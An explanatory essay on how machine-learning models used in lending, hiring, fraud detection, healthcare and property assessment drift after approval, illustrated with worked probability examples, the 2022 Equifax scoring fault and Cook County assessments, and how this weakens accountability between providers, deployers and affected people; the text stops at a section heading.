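# Model drift in automated decisions about people: accountability and human review

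## Automated decisions about people and how models drift

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of a computer system to make a decision about a person, or to produce the score or recommendation that largely settles it. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers to choose whom to interview, and tax and benefit offices to pick cases to investigate. Many of these systems use a machine-learning model, a formula that a computer derives from records of past cases. An organisation normally tests a model before approving it for use. Model drift is a change after approval that makes the model's outputs less accurate, less fair or different from those the organisation tested.

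Some legal texts use the term ADM more narrowly. In its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses it only for decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are made without meaningful human involvement. Under that definition, a loan decision is not ADM if a loan officer properly weighs a computer's score before making it. The decision still counts as ADM in the wider sense, because the score may still largely determine the outcome.

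### One loan application

When a woman applies for a loan, the lender collects data on her income, her debts, her repayment record at a credit bureau, and perhaps her bank transactions. Statisticians write these features as X and the outcome as Y, with Y = 1 if she defaults. A model converts X into a score, here an estimate of the probability that she will default. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, write the score as a function f that approximates P(Y = 1), given a person's features and demographic group. They add a decision threshold τ, so in this example the lender refuses the loan if f is at or above τ and grants it otherwise.

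The threshold is a commercial choice. A lender that earns 1 on every repaid loan and loses 4 on every default breaks even at a default risk of 20 per cent, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4, so it has reason to refuse anyone riskier. This rule works only if applicants who score 20 per cent do have a 20 per cent risk of default.

Working systems involve more steps than this. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, quotes a data scientist at a large bank who described a final score that was 85 per cent credit bureau score and 15 per cent internal score. The bank then checks what the customer can afford, so someone with an affordability figure of 1,500 might get a loan of 1,000. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) points out that the outcome, default on a granted loan, is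 itself only a proxy for creditworthiness, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

People can intervene in this process at different times. A loan officer can act as a human in the loop by examining the application before a refusal takes effect. Someone else can reopen the case after the applicant complains, but by then she may have lost the purchase the loan was for. A risk team can also supervise the whole system without opening the applicant's file, by comparing scores with repayments and moving the threshold or withdrawing the model. The team has thousands of cases to compare, while the officer has only a few but can read the applicant's documents.

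The ICO warns that an organisation that misidentifies which step is the decision can easily misjudge whether a person took part "at the right point". If software refuses every application above the threshold and an officer reads only the rest, nobody reviews the refusals. The guidance gives a similar example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency, where the sorting itself is the decision.

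### The ways a model can drift

The population that a lender deals with has a joint distribution, P(X,Y), which records how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. It splits into two parts:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in P(X,Y), the joint distribution of features and outcomes, between two sources of data. In lending, P(X) is the mix of applicants, and P(Y|X) is how often people with given features default. A model in use still relies on its estimate of the old P(Y|X), so its errors depend on whether P(X), P(Y|X) or both have changed.

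In covariate shift, the mix of people changes but the link between their features and the outcome stays the same. Suppose a lender that has always served salaried customers launches an app, and self-employed people start to apply. If self-employed people with given features default exactly as often as before, a perfect model would still estimate their risk correctly. Real models are imperfect, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) explains that they go wrong because kinds of case that were scarce in the training data become common, and the model's estimates for those cases are poor. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as its credit example of covariate shift. The example works only if a given income still carries the same risk. If inflation is driving wages up, the same salary buys less,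 so the link between income and default has changed too.

Label shift is easier to see if one splits the distribution the other way, as P(X|Y) P(Y). The outcome becomes more or less common, while the features typical of each outcome stay the same. For example, fewer people lose their jobs and fewer borrowers default, but those who do default resemble the defaulters of earlier years. P(Y|X) changes as a result. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) illustrate this with pneumonia in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. During an epidemic, the illness produces the same cough as before, but a cough becomes much stronger evidence of pneumonia. They consider a constant P(X|Y) most natural when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. In lending, a feature such as low income often causes the default, so label shift is an approximation. González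 and colleagues add that a constant P(X|Y) is hard to verify in practice.

Concept drift is a change in the link between features and outcomes that a new base rate can't account for, because the features typical of each outcome have also changed. In the United States, for example, pretrial risk assessment tools use historical data to forecast which defendants a court can safely release. Koepke and Robinson's *Danger Ahead* describes the spread of these tools while legislators in all fifty states were changing the pretrial rules. Suppose a court also starts sending reminders of hearing dates, which reduce failures to appear, according to Judicature's *Empirical Evidence*. A defendant who would once have forgotten the hearing is now more likely to appear than an identical defendant in the old records. If the reminders help forgetful people most, the ranking of defendants by risk also changes.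 People can also cause concept drift on purpose. The Kenyan data scientist in *Risk, Data, Alignment* said that customers had worked out that a busy account raised their loan limit, and that the bank capped the effect by adding other features. Once customers move money around to look active, activity is weaker evidence that they can repay.

A person's record can change even when their behavior has not. According to Fox Business' *Student loan delinquency rates highest in 21 years as COVID moratorium fades*, credit bureaus received no reports of missed payments on US federal student loans from the second quarter of 2020 to the fourth quarter of 2024. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, writing on its blog Liberty Street Economics, found that the pandemic relief had improved the credit scores of delinquent and defaulted borrowers. They estimated that more than nine million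 borrowers would face significant drops in their scores once delinquencies reappeared in the first half of 2025. Axios' *Student loan delinquencies surge as credit reporting restarts* (2025) reported a five-year high after rates that had been "artificially low". If a lender had built a model on records from the gap, the data on missed federal student loan payments would not have distinguished borrowers who were behind from those who were not. The data would have distinguished them again when reporting resumed, but the model would have had no sound way to use it.

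A provider-side change alters f itself, while the people and the link stay the same. For example, an employer rents a CV-scoring model from a supplier and interviews everyone who scores 70 or more. The supplier replaces the model, and a CV that scored 74 on Monday scores 61 on Tuesday. The Kenyan bank faces a similar risk, since a new formula at the credit bureau would feed into 85 per cent of its final score. Updates that a lender makes itself are less risky, because it knows when they will happen and can test them first. One large bank in the same study refreshed its behavioural models every month, while Moonshot, another company in the study, did so less regularly and relied on its assumptions about borrowers' psychology.

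Several of these changes can arrive together. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, divide a fall in performance between the two parts of P(X,Y). Let Z₀(x) be the model's average error for people with features x under the old link, Z₁(x) its average error under the new link, and E₀ and E₁ averages over the old and new populations. Then

change in average error = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

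The bracket is the error due to a different mix of people, and the last term is the error due to a different link between their features and outcomes. Label shift usually contributes to both, since a new default rate changes the mix of applicants and how likely applicants with given features are to default. Because the sum is an average, it may hide fairness drift, in which one group bears most of the new errors.

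### A worked example of label shift

Take a lender that built its model when 20 per cent of applicants defaulted, and that refuses anyone with a score of 20 per cent or more. Defaults then fall to 10 per cent of applicants, while the features typical of defaulters and of repayers stay the same. Bayes' theorem, written in odds, gives each applicant's risk:

odds of default = [P(features | default) / P(features | repayment)] × [P(default) / P(repayment)]

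The opening ratio is the same as before. The other falls from 0.20/0.80 to 0.10/0.90, so everybody's odds of default shrink by one factor:

(0.10/0.90) / (0.20/0.80) = 0.444

The old model gives an applicant with a score of 25 per cent odds of 0.25/0.75, or 0.333. Multiplying these by 0.444 gives odds of 0.148, which is a probability of 0.148/1.148, or about 12.9 per cent. The lender refuses her, although her true risk is below its 20 per cent limit. An old score of 36 per cent now corresponds to a true risk of 20 per cent, so the lender wrongly refuses everyone with a score between 20 and 36 per cent.

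Asiaee and Aryan prove that under this kind of shift the threshold still refuses the same share of defaulters and the same share of repayers. However, repayers can make up a larger share of the people refused. Suppose the threshold refuses 60 per cent of applicants who would default and 20 per cent of those who would repay. If the default rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent, then out of 1,000 applicants the lender goes from refusing 120 future defaulters and 160 future repayers to refusing 60 and 180. People who would have repaid now account for three in four refusals, up from four in seven.

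A better model would not have solved the lender's problem, because even the best possible classifier needs its probabilities corrected when outcome rates change. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows this with a classifier that is optimal for a population in which two outcomes are equally common, then applied to one in which they occur at rates of 20 and 80 per cent. The correction is simple once the new rate is known. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes how to update the predicted probabilities directly using the ratio of new to old prevalence. But a lender learns the new default rate only as loans are repaid or default, and the correction is right only if the change was label shift.

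### Calibration, and what counts as drift

The lender's model is no longer calibrated, meaning that its predicted rates no longer match the actual rates. In a calibrated model, 20 per cent of the people who score 20 per cent have the outcome. González and colleagues define calibration relative to a particular sample, and note that a model cannot in general be well calibrated for two samples if label shift has occurred between them. Approval tests therefore establish calibration only for the population tested.

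Calibration is separate from ranking. Multiplying everybody's odds by 0.444 leaves the applicants in the same order, so a lender that funds its 1,000 safest applicants would choose the same people as before. A lender with a fixed threshold would choose incorrectly, and AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, would not reveal the problem. AUROC is the chance that a random defaulter has a higher score than a random repayer.

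Shoeibi and colleagues trained three types of model on 2013 loans from the US lending platform LendingClub and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The observed default rate was 15.6 per cent in 2013 and 23.3 per cent in 2016. AUROC barely changed, and for the best model it was 0.652 on the 2013 loans and 0.659 on the 2016 loans. But on the 2016 loans, predicted and actual default rates differed by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Adding a single constant to all of a model's scores, on the log-odds scale, removed between 64 and 93 per cent of that gap. If the whole change were label shift, the odds of default would have risen by a factor of 1.64, and a borrower with a score of 15 per cent would have had a true risk of about 22.5 per cent.

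The researchers do not go that far. Their data include only resolved loans and omit each loan's length and the date its outcome was recorded, so the later default rate may partly reflect which loans were included. Their checks would also have missed subtle concept drift. When they introduced artificial drift of different sizes, the checks responded clearly only to the largest, and only for one type of model.

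The same study also found a fault that was not drift. One type of model, a random forest, gave scores that were too extreme in 2016. It had done so by a slightly larger margin on the 2013 loans, and the researchers attributed the fault to the model. Checking data from the time of approval reveals an error that was there from the start, whereas drift causes errors after sound approval tests. An organisation that kept no record of those tests will struggle to tell whether its model has drifted or was always wrong.

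In an ordinary coding error, the program departs from its specification, for instance by reading a monthly income as an annual one, and a programmer can find the mistake by comparing the code with the specification. When a model drifts because the world has changed, the code still does what its makers intended, but the scores are wrong. A bug that corrupts an input field after approval is a coding error that causes drift, since the approval tests no longer describe what the model produces.

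### Accountability

The applicant with the 12.9 per cent risk will want to know why the lender refused her, and the lender can truthfully say that her score was above the threshold. That explains the model's output, but accountability requires the lender to justify relying on the model after defaults had halved.

The definition of accountability that fits best here comes from Bovens (2007), who describes it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor may be an official or an organisation, and the forum a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament. Bovens requires the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is merely supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" to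 "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. Transparency alone does not meet this definition. A lender could publish its model's error rates every month and remain unaccountable if no particular body was responsible for questioning them.

Bovens wrote about European government, but his test also applies to a refused loan. Someone must be able to demand reasons from whoever approved the model, left it in use or changed it, and those may be separate organisations. An accountability gap exists when a person is harmed and no party has to explain the decision, correct it and bear the consequences.

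There are four competing views on how to prevent that. Supporters of human review want a competent person to examine each decision before it takes effect. Others would instead monitor the model by checking its scores against outcomes and controlling every update. Sceptics argue that neither review nor monitoring can make up for an institution's failure to justify using the system, and that organisations should leave some decisions about people unautomated. Advocates of wider automation argue that human deciders are slow and inconsistent too. They would let machines decide more, as long as the people affected can contest a decision and have it put right.

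## Why drift does more harm when the decision is about a person

The value of these remedies depends on how much harm drift does. A shop whose sales forecast has drifted orders too many coats and can count the unsold ones by spring. When drift in a lender's model leads it to refuse a woman who would have repaid, neither of them may ever find out that the refusal was a mistake. Drift does more harm in decisions about people because one model is used to judge many of them, a refusal hides what would have happened otherwise, errors fall unevenly on different groups, and no one can learn much from a single decision.

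### One fault, thousands of applicants

A loan officer who misreads a file harms one applicant, and her colleagues make different mistakes on other files. A model repeats its mistake on every file with the same features. The number of decisions that change depends on how many people have scores near the threshold. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a credit score of 640 or more, and 400 applicants have each score from 640 to 649. If a fault takes 10 points off every score, an applicant who drops from 720 to 710 still gets her loan, but the lender refuses 4,000 people whom it would have approved the day before.

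In 2022 a fault of this kind occurred at Equifax, one of the three major US credit bureaus. Equifax (2022) said that a coding issue on an old server had affected the calculation of some credit scores between 17 March and 6 April. Inman (2022), a property news outlet, relayed an account that an anonymous source in the credit resale industry had given to National Mortgage Professional. The source said that a technology change had put wrong values into inputs such as the number of recent credit inquiries and the age of a borrower's oldest account. According to the source, about 12 per cent of scores were wrong, roughly 9 per cent by 10 points or less, under 3 per cent by 11 to 20 points, and under 1 per cent by more than 20. The 12 per cent figure is better supported than the other details because the mortgage company Freddie Mac also gave it to clients, in an alert on 1 June, and attributed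 it to Equifax (KSL NewsRadio, *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers*).

On these figures, about three in four of the wrong scores moved by no more than 10 points, which matters only to someone close to a threshold. But lenders also use scores to set interest rates, so even a borrower in no danger of refusal can cross a threshold. Money's *Credit Score Snafu*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some errors exceeded 20 points in either direction, enough to turn an approval into a refusal. It also reported that the scores went to lenders including JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally, so someone refused by one bank could take the same wrong score to the next. Errors in both directions are also hard to detect from a lender's totals, because wrongful approvals offset wrongful refusals and the approval rate may look normal.

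It is unclear how many people received a different decision. Fortune (2022), also citing the Journal, reported that millions of consumers had inaccurate scores. Equifax counted fewer than 300,000 whose scores had moved by 25 points or more, and said that, on its initial analysis, only a small number might have received a different decision. It needed the lenders' help to establish the effect because the lenders had made the decisions.

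Equifax attributed the episode to a coding fault, and borrowers themselves had not changed. Some commentators took it for statistical drift, and Krishna Gade of Fiddler AI, a company that sells model monitoring, speculated to VentureBeat (2022) that "data drift" might be responsible. A real change in a widely used input would push people across the same thresholds, probably more slowly, and there would be no faulty code to correct.

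### Outcomes that a refusal hides

To find out that the world has changed, a lender needs outcomes, and every refusal prevents one.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to the lender with the 20 per cent threshold. It accepts 8,000, of whom 8 per cent default, and refuses 2,000, of whom 30 per cent would have defaulted. Then hiring picks up in the trades where most of the refused applicants work, and the share of them who would default falls to 12 per cent, while the default rate among the accepted applicants stays at 8 per cent.

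| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted borrowers who default (recorded) | 640 | 640 |
| Refused applicants who would default (not recorded) | 600 | 240 |
| Refused applicants who would repay (not recorded) | 1,400 | 1,760 |
| Lender's result if it had lent to the refused group | −1,000 | +800 |

The bottom row assumes, as before, that the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. Lending to the refused group would now be profitable. The lender turns away 360 more people who would repay, yet still reports a default rate of 8 per cent. If risk had risen among the 8,000 borrowers instead, the lender would have lost money and looked for the cause. It therefore tends to discover errors that lose it money on loans it made, but to miss errors that lead it to refuse people who would repay. A rival could expose the mistake by lending to the refused group, but not if it relied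 on the same bureau score and refused them too.

The refused applicants' forms are still on file, and in some circumstances they are enough to estimate the new default rate. Asiaee and Aryan show that, under label shift, an organisation can estimate the new outcome rate from unlabelled cases (those with no recorded outcome). With the same threshold, the lender still refuses the same shares of future defaulters and repayers, so a change in the overall refusal rate means the default rate has changed, and the lender can calculate by how much. In the example, though, the lender refuses 20 per cent of applicants both before and after the drift. The calculation would therefore return the old default rate across all applicants, 12.4 per cent, although the true rate has fallen to 8.8 per cent. It fails because the example involves concept drift, in which the refused applicants have become safer but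 look the same on paper.

To measure directly whether the default rate has changed among the people its model rejects, the lender would have to lend to some of them. If the rate hasn't changed, each of those loans loses 0.5 on average, so the test is expensive. But if the lender skips the test and trains a new model on its accepted borrowers, that model will also miss any change among the people the old one rejected.

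Courts have a similar problem with defendants they detain before trial. If reminders about hearings help more people return to court, a risk tool built on records from before the reminders will tend to overstate defendants' risk of missing court. The reforms that Koepke and Robinson describe aim to reduce jail populations by detaining fewer poor, low-risk defendants, the same people this error could keep in jail. A judge who accepts the score and detains one of them will never learn whether that defendant would have returned. These are reasons to expect overprediction, but they don't establish how often it happens. Courts that release people despite high scores can measure it from their appearance records.

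### When one group changes and another does not

If the 2,000 refused applicants came mostly from one region or one ethnic group, that group would bear almost all the new errors. Asiaee and Aryan study a form of this problem that they call group-conditional prior probability shift. In this form, label shift differs between groups, so the outcome may become more common in one group while it stays level or falls in another.

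Their main result is that some measures of fairness can't change under this kind of shift and others almost always do. Take a benefit office whose fraud model catches 80 per cent of fraudulent claimants and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest ones. Both rates are the same in every group and, as with the lender's refusals under label shift, they hold when fraud becomes rarer. The share of flagged people who are guilty does not. With π for the fraud rate, that share is

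guilty share = 0.80π / [0.80π + 0.10(1 − π)]

When 20 per cent of a group commits fraud, the formula gives the share of flags that are correct as 0.16/0.24, or 66.7 per cent. If fraud in that group falls to 10 per cent, the share drops to 0.08/0.17, or 47.1 per cent. Among 10,000 claimants, the office used to flag 1,600 guilty people and 800 honest ones. It now flags 800 guilty people and 900 honest ones, so most of the people it investigates in this group are honest. In a second group, where fraud has stayed at 20 per cent, two-thirds of flags are still correct.

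People can disagree about whether this is unfair. An honest claimant's chance of a wrongful flag is still 10 per cent in both groups. The model therefore still meets equalised odds, the fairness standard that requires equal error rates across groups, and Asiaee and Aryan give that stability as a reason to choose the standard where outcome rates are likely to shift. The harm depends on what the office does with a flag. If it only opens a file and checks the evidence, the extra 100 honest people flagged lose some time. If investigators have learned that two flags in three are right and suspend payments on that basis, they will now be wrong more often than right about one group, and a regular check of the model's error rates would not reveal this.

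Demographic parity, by contrast, requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Both groups started at 24 per cent, but the group with less fraud is now at 17 per cent. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model can't satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift unless it cannot distinguish the two outcomes at all or the groups' rates change in one particular proportion. They tested their theory on synthetic and semi-synthetic data. In practice, fraudsters also change their methods, which would alter the 80 per cent figure.

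The share of flags that are correct does fall in live systems. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a score to predict hospitalisation or death for more than 5 million veterans. Its positive predictive value (the medical name for that share) fell by about 4 per cent between 2016 and 2021, according to an HMP Global Learning Network interview with the oncologist Ravi Parikh. That figure alone isn't enough to tell how much of the fall came from a change in how common the outcomes were and how much from a change in the error rates.

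Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed groups separately, over a longer period and with recorded outcomes. They trained models on VA operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission or pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The data covered 1.74 million surgical cases. They compared Black with White patients and women with men, and measured fairness drift as changes in the gap between each pair of groups.

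Some gaps between groups widened, while others stayed stable or shrank. All three models were more accurate for women than for men at the outset, and that gap widened. The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and White patients, but lost more for Black patients. The readmission model's overall performance drifted while its racial gaps stayed stable. The choice of measure could also reverse the conclusion. The pneumonia model's accuracy gap between women and men grew over the decade, but its calibration gap shrank, so a hospital that tracked only calibration would have recorded an improvement in fairness. The calibration gap shrank because predictions for men got worse.

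Davis and colleagues also ran a second version of each model, with an automatic detector that monitored calibration across all patients and triggered a correction when it worsened. The mortality model needed two corrections, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. The corrections returned the accuracy gap between women and men to near its starting size for readmission, slowed its growth for mortality and had no effect on it for pneumonia. In the pneumonia model, the corrections also improved calibration more for men than for women, so the calibration gap, which drift had been narrowing, widened again. Davis and colleagues think the likely reason is that men accounted for about 91 per cent of the cases.

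The study was exploratory. It made many comparisons, and some quarters included few women. The models were built for the research, so no surgeon acted on them. This limits what the results imply about harm to patients, but because the predictions didn't prevent any outcomes, changes in accuracy could be seen across all the patients.

### Property tax in Cook County

In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, homeowners' property tax bills depended on a model. Property tax in the United States is proportional to a local assessor's valuation of the home, so owners of equally valuable homes should receive equal assessments. Cook County had long over-assessed cheap homes relative to expensive ones. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) compared assessments with sale prices to examine what happened when the county replaced its old method with machine learning.

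Until 2018 the county fitted a separate linear regression for each township, and staff then adjusted the estimates by hand without documenting the changes. Using one set of coefficients for a whole township pulls estimates towards the middle of the market, which overvalues the cheapest homes. A new assessor introduced gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The new system also used richer data, including flood risk and airport noise. The county reassesses a third of its territory each year and keeps values fixed between reassessments, so it first applied the system to Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu could therefore study the same system in three housing markets.

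For each sale, Liu divided the assessed value A by the price P and estimated how the ratio varied with price among homes in the same township:

ln(A/P) = local average + slope × ln(P)

If the slope is zero, cheap and expensive homes have the same ratio. If it is negative, the owners of cheap homes pay tax on a larger fraction of what their homes are worth. Chicago's slope in 2020 was about −0.43, so a home that sold for twice as much as another had a ratio about 26 per cent lower.

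Average assessments move for many reasons, and in 2020 the county cut values everywhere because of the pandemic. Liu therefore compared changes in slopes:

effect = change in Chicago's slope − change in the slope of suburbs still waiting for the new system

This isolates the effect of the reform only if Chicago's slope would have changed in the same way as the suburbs' without it. The slopes showed no clear sign of diverging in the year before the reform.

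Chicago's slope rose by 0.216 over the two years after its reassessment, which removed about half of the distortion. The home at twice the price now had a ratio about 14 per cent lower. In Liu's illustration, the assessment of a $200,000 home falls by about $39,000 relative to that of a $543,000 home, which would save the cheaper home's owner about $660 a year if she received the whole adjustment. The average error in Chicago's assessments fell from 40 to 28 per cent. Among homes of equal price, assessments also became less dependent on a neighbourhood's share of Black and Hispanic residents. That estimate is less certain, and similar changes appeared at reassessments in the suburbs.

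The data include 176,567 sales but only three regions. In a test designed for so few regions, the probability of getting a result this large by chance is 3 per cent if the analysis accounts for neighbourhood racial composition and 8 per cent if it does not. Liu also checked whether new management could explain the gain. The same assessor had reassessed the northern suburbs in 2019 and the southern ones in 2020, before the new system was ready, and the slope changed by at most 0.05. The estimate combines the effects of the new software, data and review rules, which Liu does not separate.

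The reform had no detectable effect on the slope in the suburbs. The northern suburbs had little to correct, since their average error was 17.1 per cent before the reform and 15.9 per cent after it. The result in the southern suburbs is more puzzling, because their slope in 2017 was −0.46, as bad as Chicago's, yet the estimated effect of the 2023 reassessment was close to zero.

This is largely because the housing market had already moved. While the 2017 assessments were in force, the southern slope went from −0.46 to −0.38 although no assessed value changed. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. For example, if a $100,000 home is assessed at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000, their ratios of assessed value to price are 1.2 and 0.9, so the owner of the cheaper home pays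 a third more tax per dollar of value. If her home then doubles in price and the other gains a quarter, the ratios become 0.6 and 0.72, and she pays a sixth less than the other owner. The actual change was smaller, because much of the slope comes from differences between homes in the same neighbourhood.

The boom then stalled, and in 2023 prices rose by 4 per cent in the cheapest southern neighbourhoods and 6 per cent in the most expensive. The new model had valued each neighbourhood at roughly the level its prices had reached, so its values were too high where prices had been climbing fastest. In Chicago, prices in such neighbourhoods kept climbing after the reassessment, so the same model set values there too low, which favoured owners of cheap homes. Liu compares how far each reform shifted the part of the slope that reflects differences between neighbourhoods, and attributes about half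 of the gap between Chicago and the south to the reforms' starting points and half to where the new values ended up. The southern assessments under the new system were also no more accurate than those of 2020, which Liu explains only tentatively.

The frozen 2017 values came from the old regressions, so their drift isn't evidence against machine learning. Any fixed set of values would have drifted in that market. The drift also lowered the share of the tax paid by owners of cheap homes. Liu cites research on the opposite case in Detroit, where prices fell faster than assessments and the tax became much more regressive. Cook County is strong evidence that fairness can change while a system's outputs stay the same, but weaker evidence that the change usually hurts poorer people. The timing of audits also matters, because an auditor who looked only at Chicago in 2021 would have expected gains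 that the suburbs never received.

### What one applicant can tell

A refused borrower can't look up similar applicants the way a homeowner who doubts her assessment can look up what similar homes sold for. The borrower's own refusal is also very weak evidence that the model has drifted. Suppose drift raises a lender's refusal rate from 20 to 24 per cent. A refusal is only 1.2 times as likely from the drifted model as from the sound one. If the borrower had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the model had drifted, her refusal should raise that to just under 12 per cent. Across 10,000 applications, the lender sees about 2,400 refusals instead of the expected 2,000, and chance alone would typically move that total by only about 40.

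Staff who see many of a model's outputs have the same advantage. Davis and colleagues describe a hospital model that issued alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its alerts rose by 43 per cent early in the pandemic, which no single patient could have noticed, and the model was out of use for a time as a result.

The borrower's own records may even mislead her. Equifax said that the 2022 fault had not changed the information in consumer credit reports. A borrower who ordered her report after a refusal would have found it correct and might reasonably have concluded that the refusal was sound. Equifax told its business customers first. Its chief executive said at an investor conference in June that it had been working with them for five or six weeks. Equifax published the dates of the fault on 2 August, almost four months after the repair. It advised people to contact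 the lender if they had sought credit on those dates and thought the fault might have affected the decision. The applicant therefore has to suspect an error in a score whose inputs she can't inspect.

People struggle to get even visible errors corrected. Inman cited the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, which analysed 700,000 complaints and concluded that credit bureaus had "little incentive to treat consumers fairly when their credit reports have errors". In Cook County, where owners can appeal against an assessment, Liu found that owners of more expensive homes appealed more often, won more often and obtained larger reductions. Owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents were less likely to appeal or to have a professional representative. The reform's effect on the slope was almost the same after both stages of appeal as before them, so appeals did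 not undo Chicago's gain. But if a model drifts against people who seldom appeal, a low number of appeals is poor evidence that its decisions are right.

### Models that judge no one

A model error can affect many decisions at once even when they are not about people. The property company Zillow relied on a valuation model to set the prices it paid for homes, and Liu notes that it left the business after large losses when prices stopped rising as the model had predicted. One wrong assumption affected many purchases, just as one wrong input affected many credit scores. But because Zillow owned the houses, it bore the losses itself, saw the resale prices and had a strong reason to stop.

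Outcomes can also be missing when a decision isn't about a person, but they are usually easier to recover. A company that declines to buy a house can look up what it later sells for. A factory whose model rejects parts can test a few to destruction. A lender can test its model by lending to people it would normally refuse, but those who default end up with a debt they can't repay and a damaged credit record.

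Drift may also make a sales forecast worse for coats than for umbrellas. The shop owns both, so a profit on one can make up for a loss on the other, and the shop's total fairly measures what the drift has cost. With loan applicants, one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss. If drift leads a lender to refuse one creditworthy person and accept another whom it would once have wrongly refused, the lender's accounts may balance, but the person refused still has no loan.

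A single case is weak evidence of drift, but this matters least when a model is not used to judge people, because the organisation that bears the loss normally has all the cases. Cook County falls in between. Its model values houses and does not need to predict what owners will do, but the owners pay the tax bills. The assessor's office has the records that would reveal the drift, but it loses nothing if an owner's share of the tax is too high.

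## How accountability is lost when a model changes after approval

The Cook County assessor ran its own model. An organisation that rents a model knows less about it, because the supplier can change it without notice. In the earlier hiring example, a CV that scored 74 on Monday scored 61 on Tuesday, below the employer's threshold, because the supplier had replaced the model. A woman who applied on Tuesday asks why she was not offered an interview.

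The supplier, or provider, knows that it replaced the model but did not know where this employer had set its threshold or which applicants fell below it. The employer, or deployer, knows both but did not know about the replacement. The manager who signed the rejection saw a score of 61 and had no reason to suspect that the same CV would have scored 74 a day earlier. The auditor who tested the old model for bias in the spring did not know that the employer would be using a different one by the autumn. The applicant still has no explanation for the rejection, even though all four may be telling the truth.

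Knowledge can also be divided within one organisation. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happens when a firm automates decisions about its customers. Before automation, managers wrote rules, front-line staff applied them, a compliance team checked the staff, and internal auditors reported to the board. Afterwards, developers translate the managers' objectives into a form that a computer can optimise, and the computer derives the rules from data. Managers may understand too little to instruct the developers, and the developers may not know the business. Auditors who used to ask staff for their reasons may find rules that nobody can read. So even at a lender that builds its own model, a manager may approve an update without being able to tell how it will affect applicants.

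### Three theories and a reply

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, applies the idea to rented AI models, where the deployer must answer for a system while the provider controls the model inside it. Thompson argued that officials should still be judged individually, by what they contributed and by what they knew or should have known. On that view, an employer that never asked its supplier about updates has a poor excuse for not knowing about one.

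The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning while in use can come to behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Blaming either of them would then be unfair, and Matthias called the result a responsibility gap. He thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines.

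Matthias's argument applies poorly to most model drift. A lender's model usually stays fixed while its applicants change. The lender can't predict when default rates will change, but it knows they will at some point and can check for it. When a supplier replaces a model, somebody has decided to do so. A model that retrains itself on new data comes closest to the machines Matthias had in mind, but even then somebody chose to let it retrain without a check.

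The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish wrote about people who receive too much blame. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which public attention settled on the operators' and pilots' errors. In the hiring example, this person would be the manager who signed the rejection. Blaming her would not close the accountability gap implied by Bovens's definition, because she can neither explain the score nor repair the model.

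Many people reply that there is no gap in responsibility, because the employer chose to rent the model, set the threshold and could have refused a supplier that would not promise to announce updates. In their view, the employer accepted the risk of an unannounced change by using the model anyway. The Australian government's guidance page *Accountability* similarly advises agencies to make sure that the agency or the relevant decision-maker remains responsible for any government decision that involves AI, and to consider how they will assess and test later changes to the system. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), a ruling by a federal judge in California, also states that employers can't escape liability under US discrimination law by delegating a function such as hiring to a third party.

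The reply is convincing about who should be held accountable, but the problem then becomes one of proof and enforcement. The applicant must show that the model changed and that she lost the interview because of the change, and then find a body that will act on it. The reply also assumes that a careful deployer could find out what its supplier had done. Facchini's audit provides some evidence on that assumption.

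### An audit repeated over 13 months

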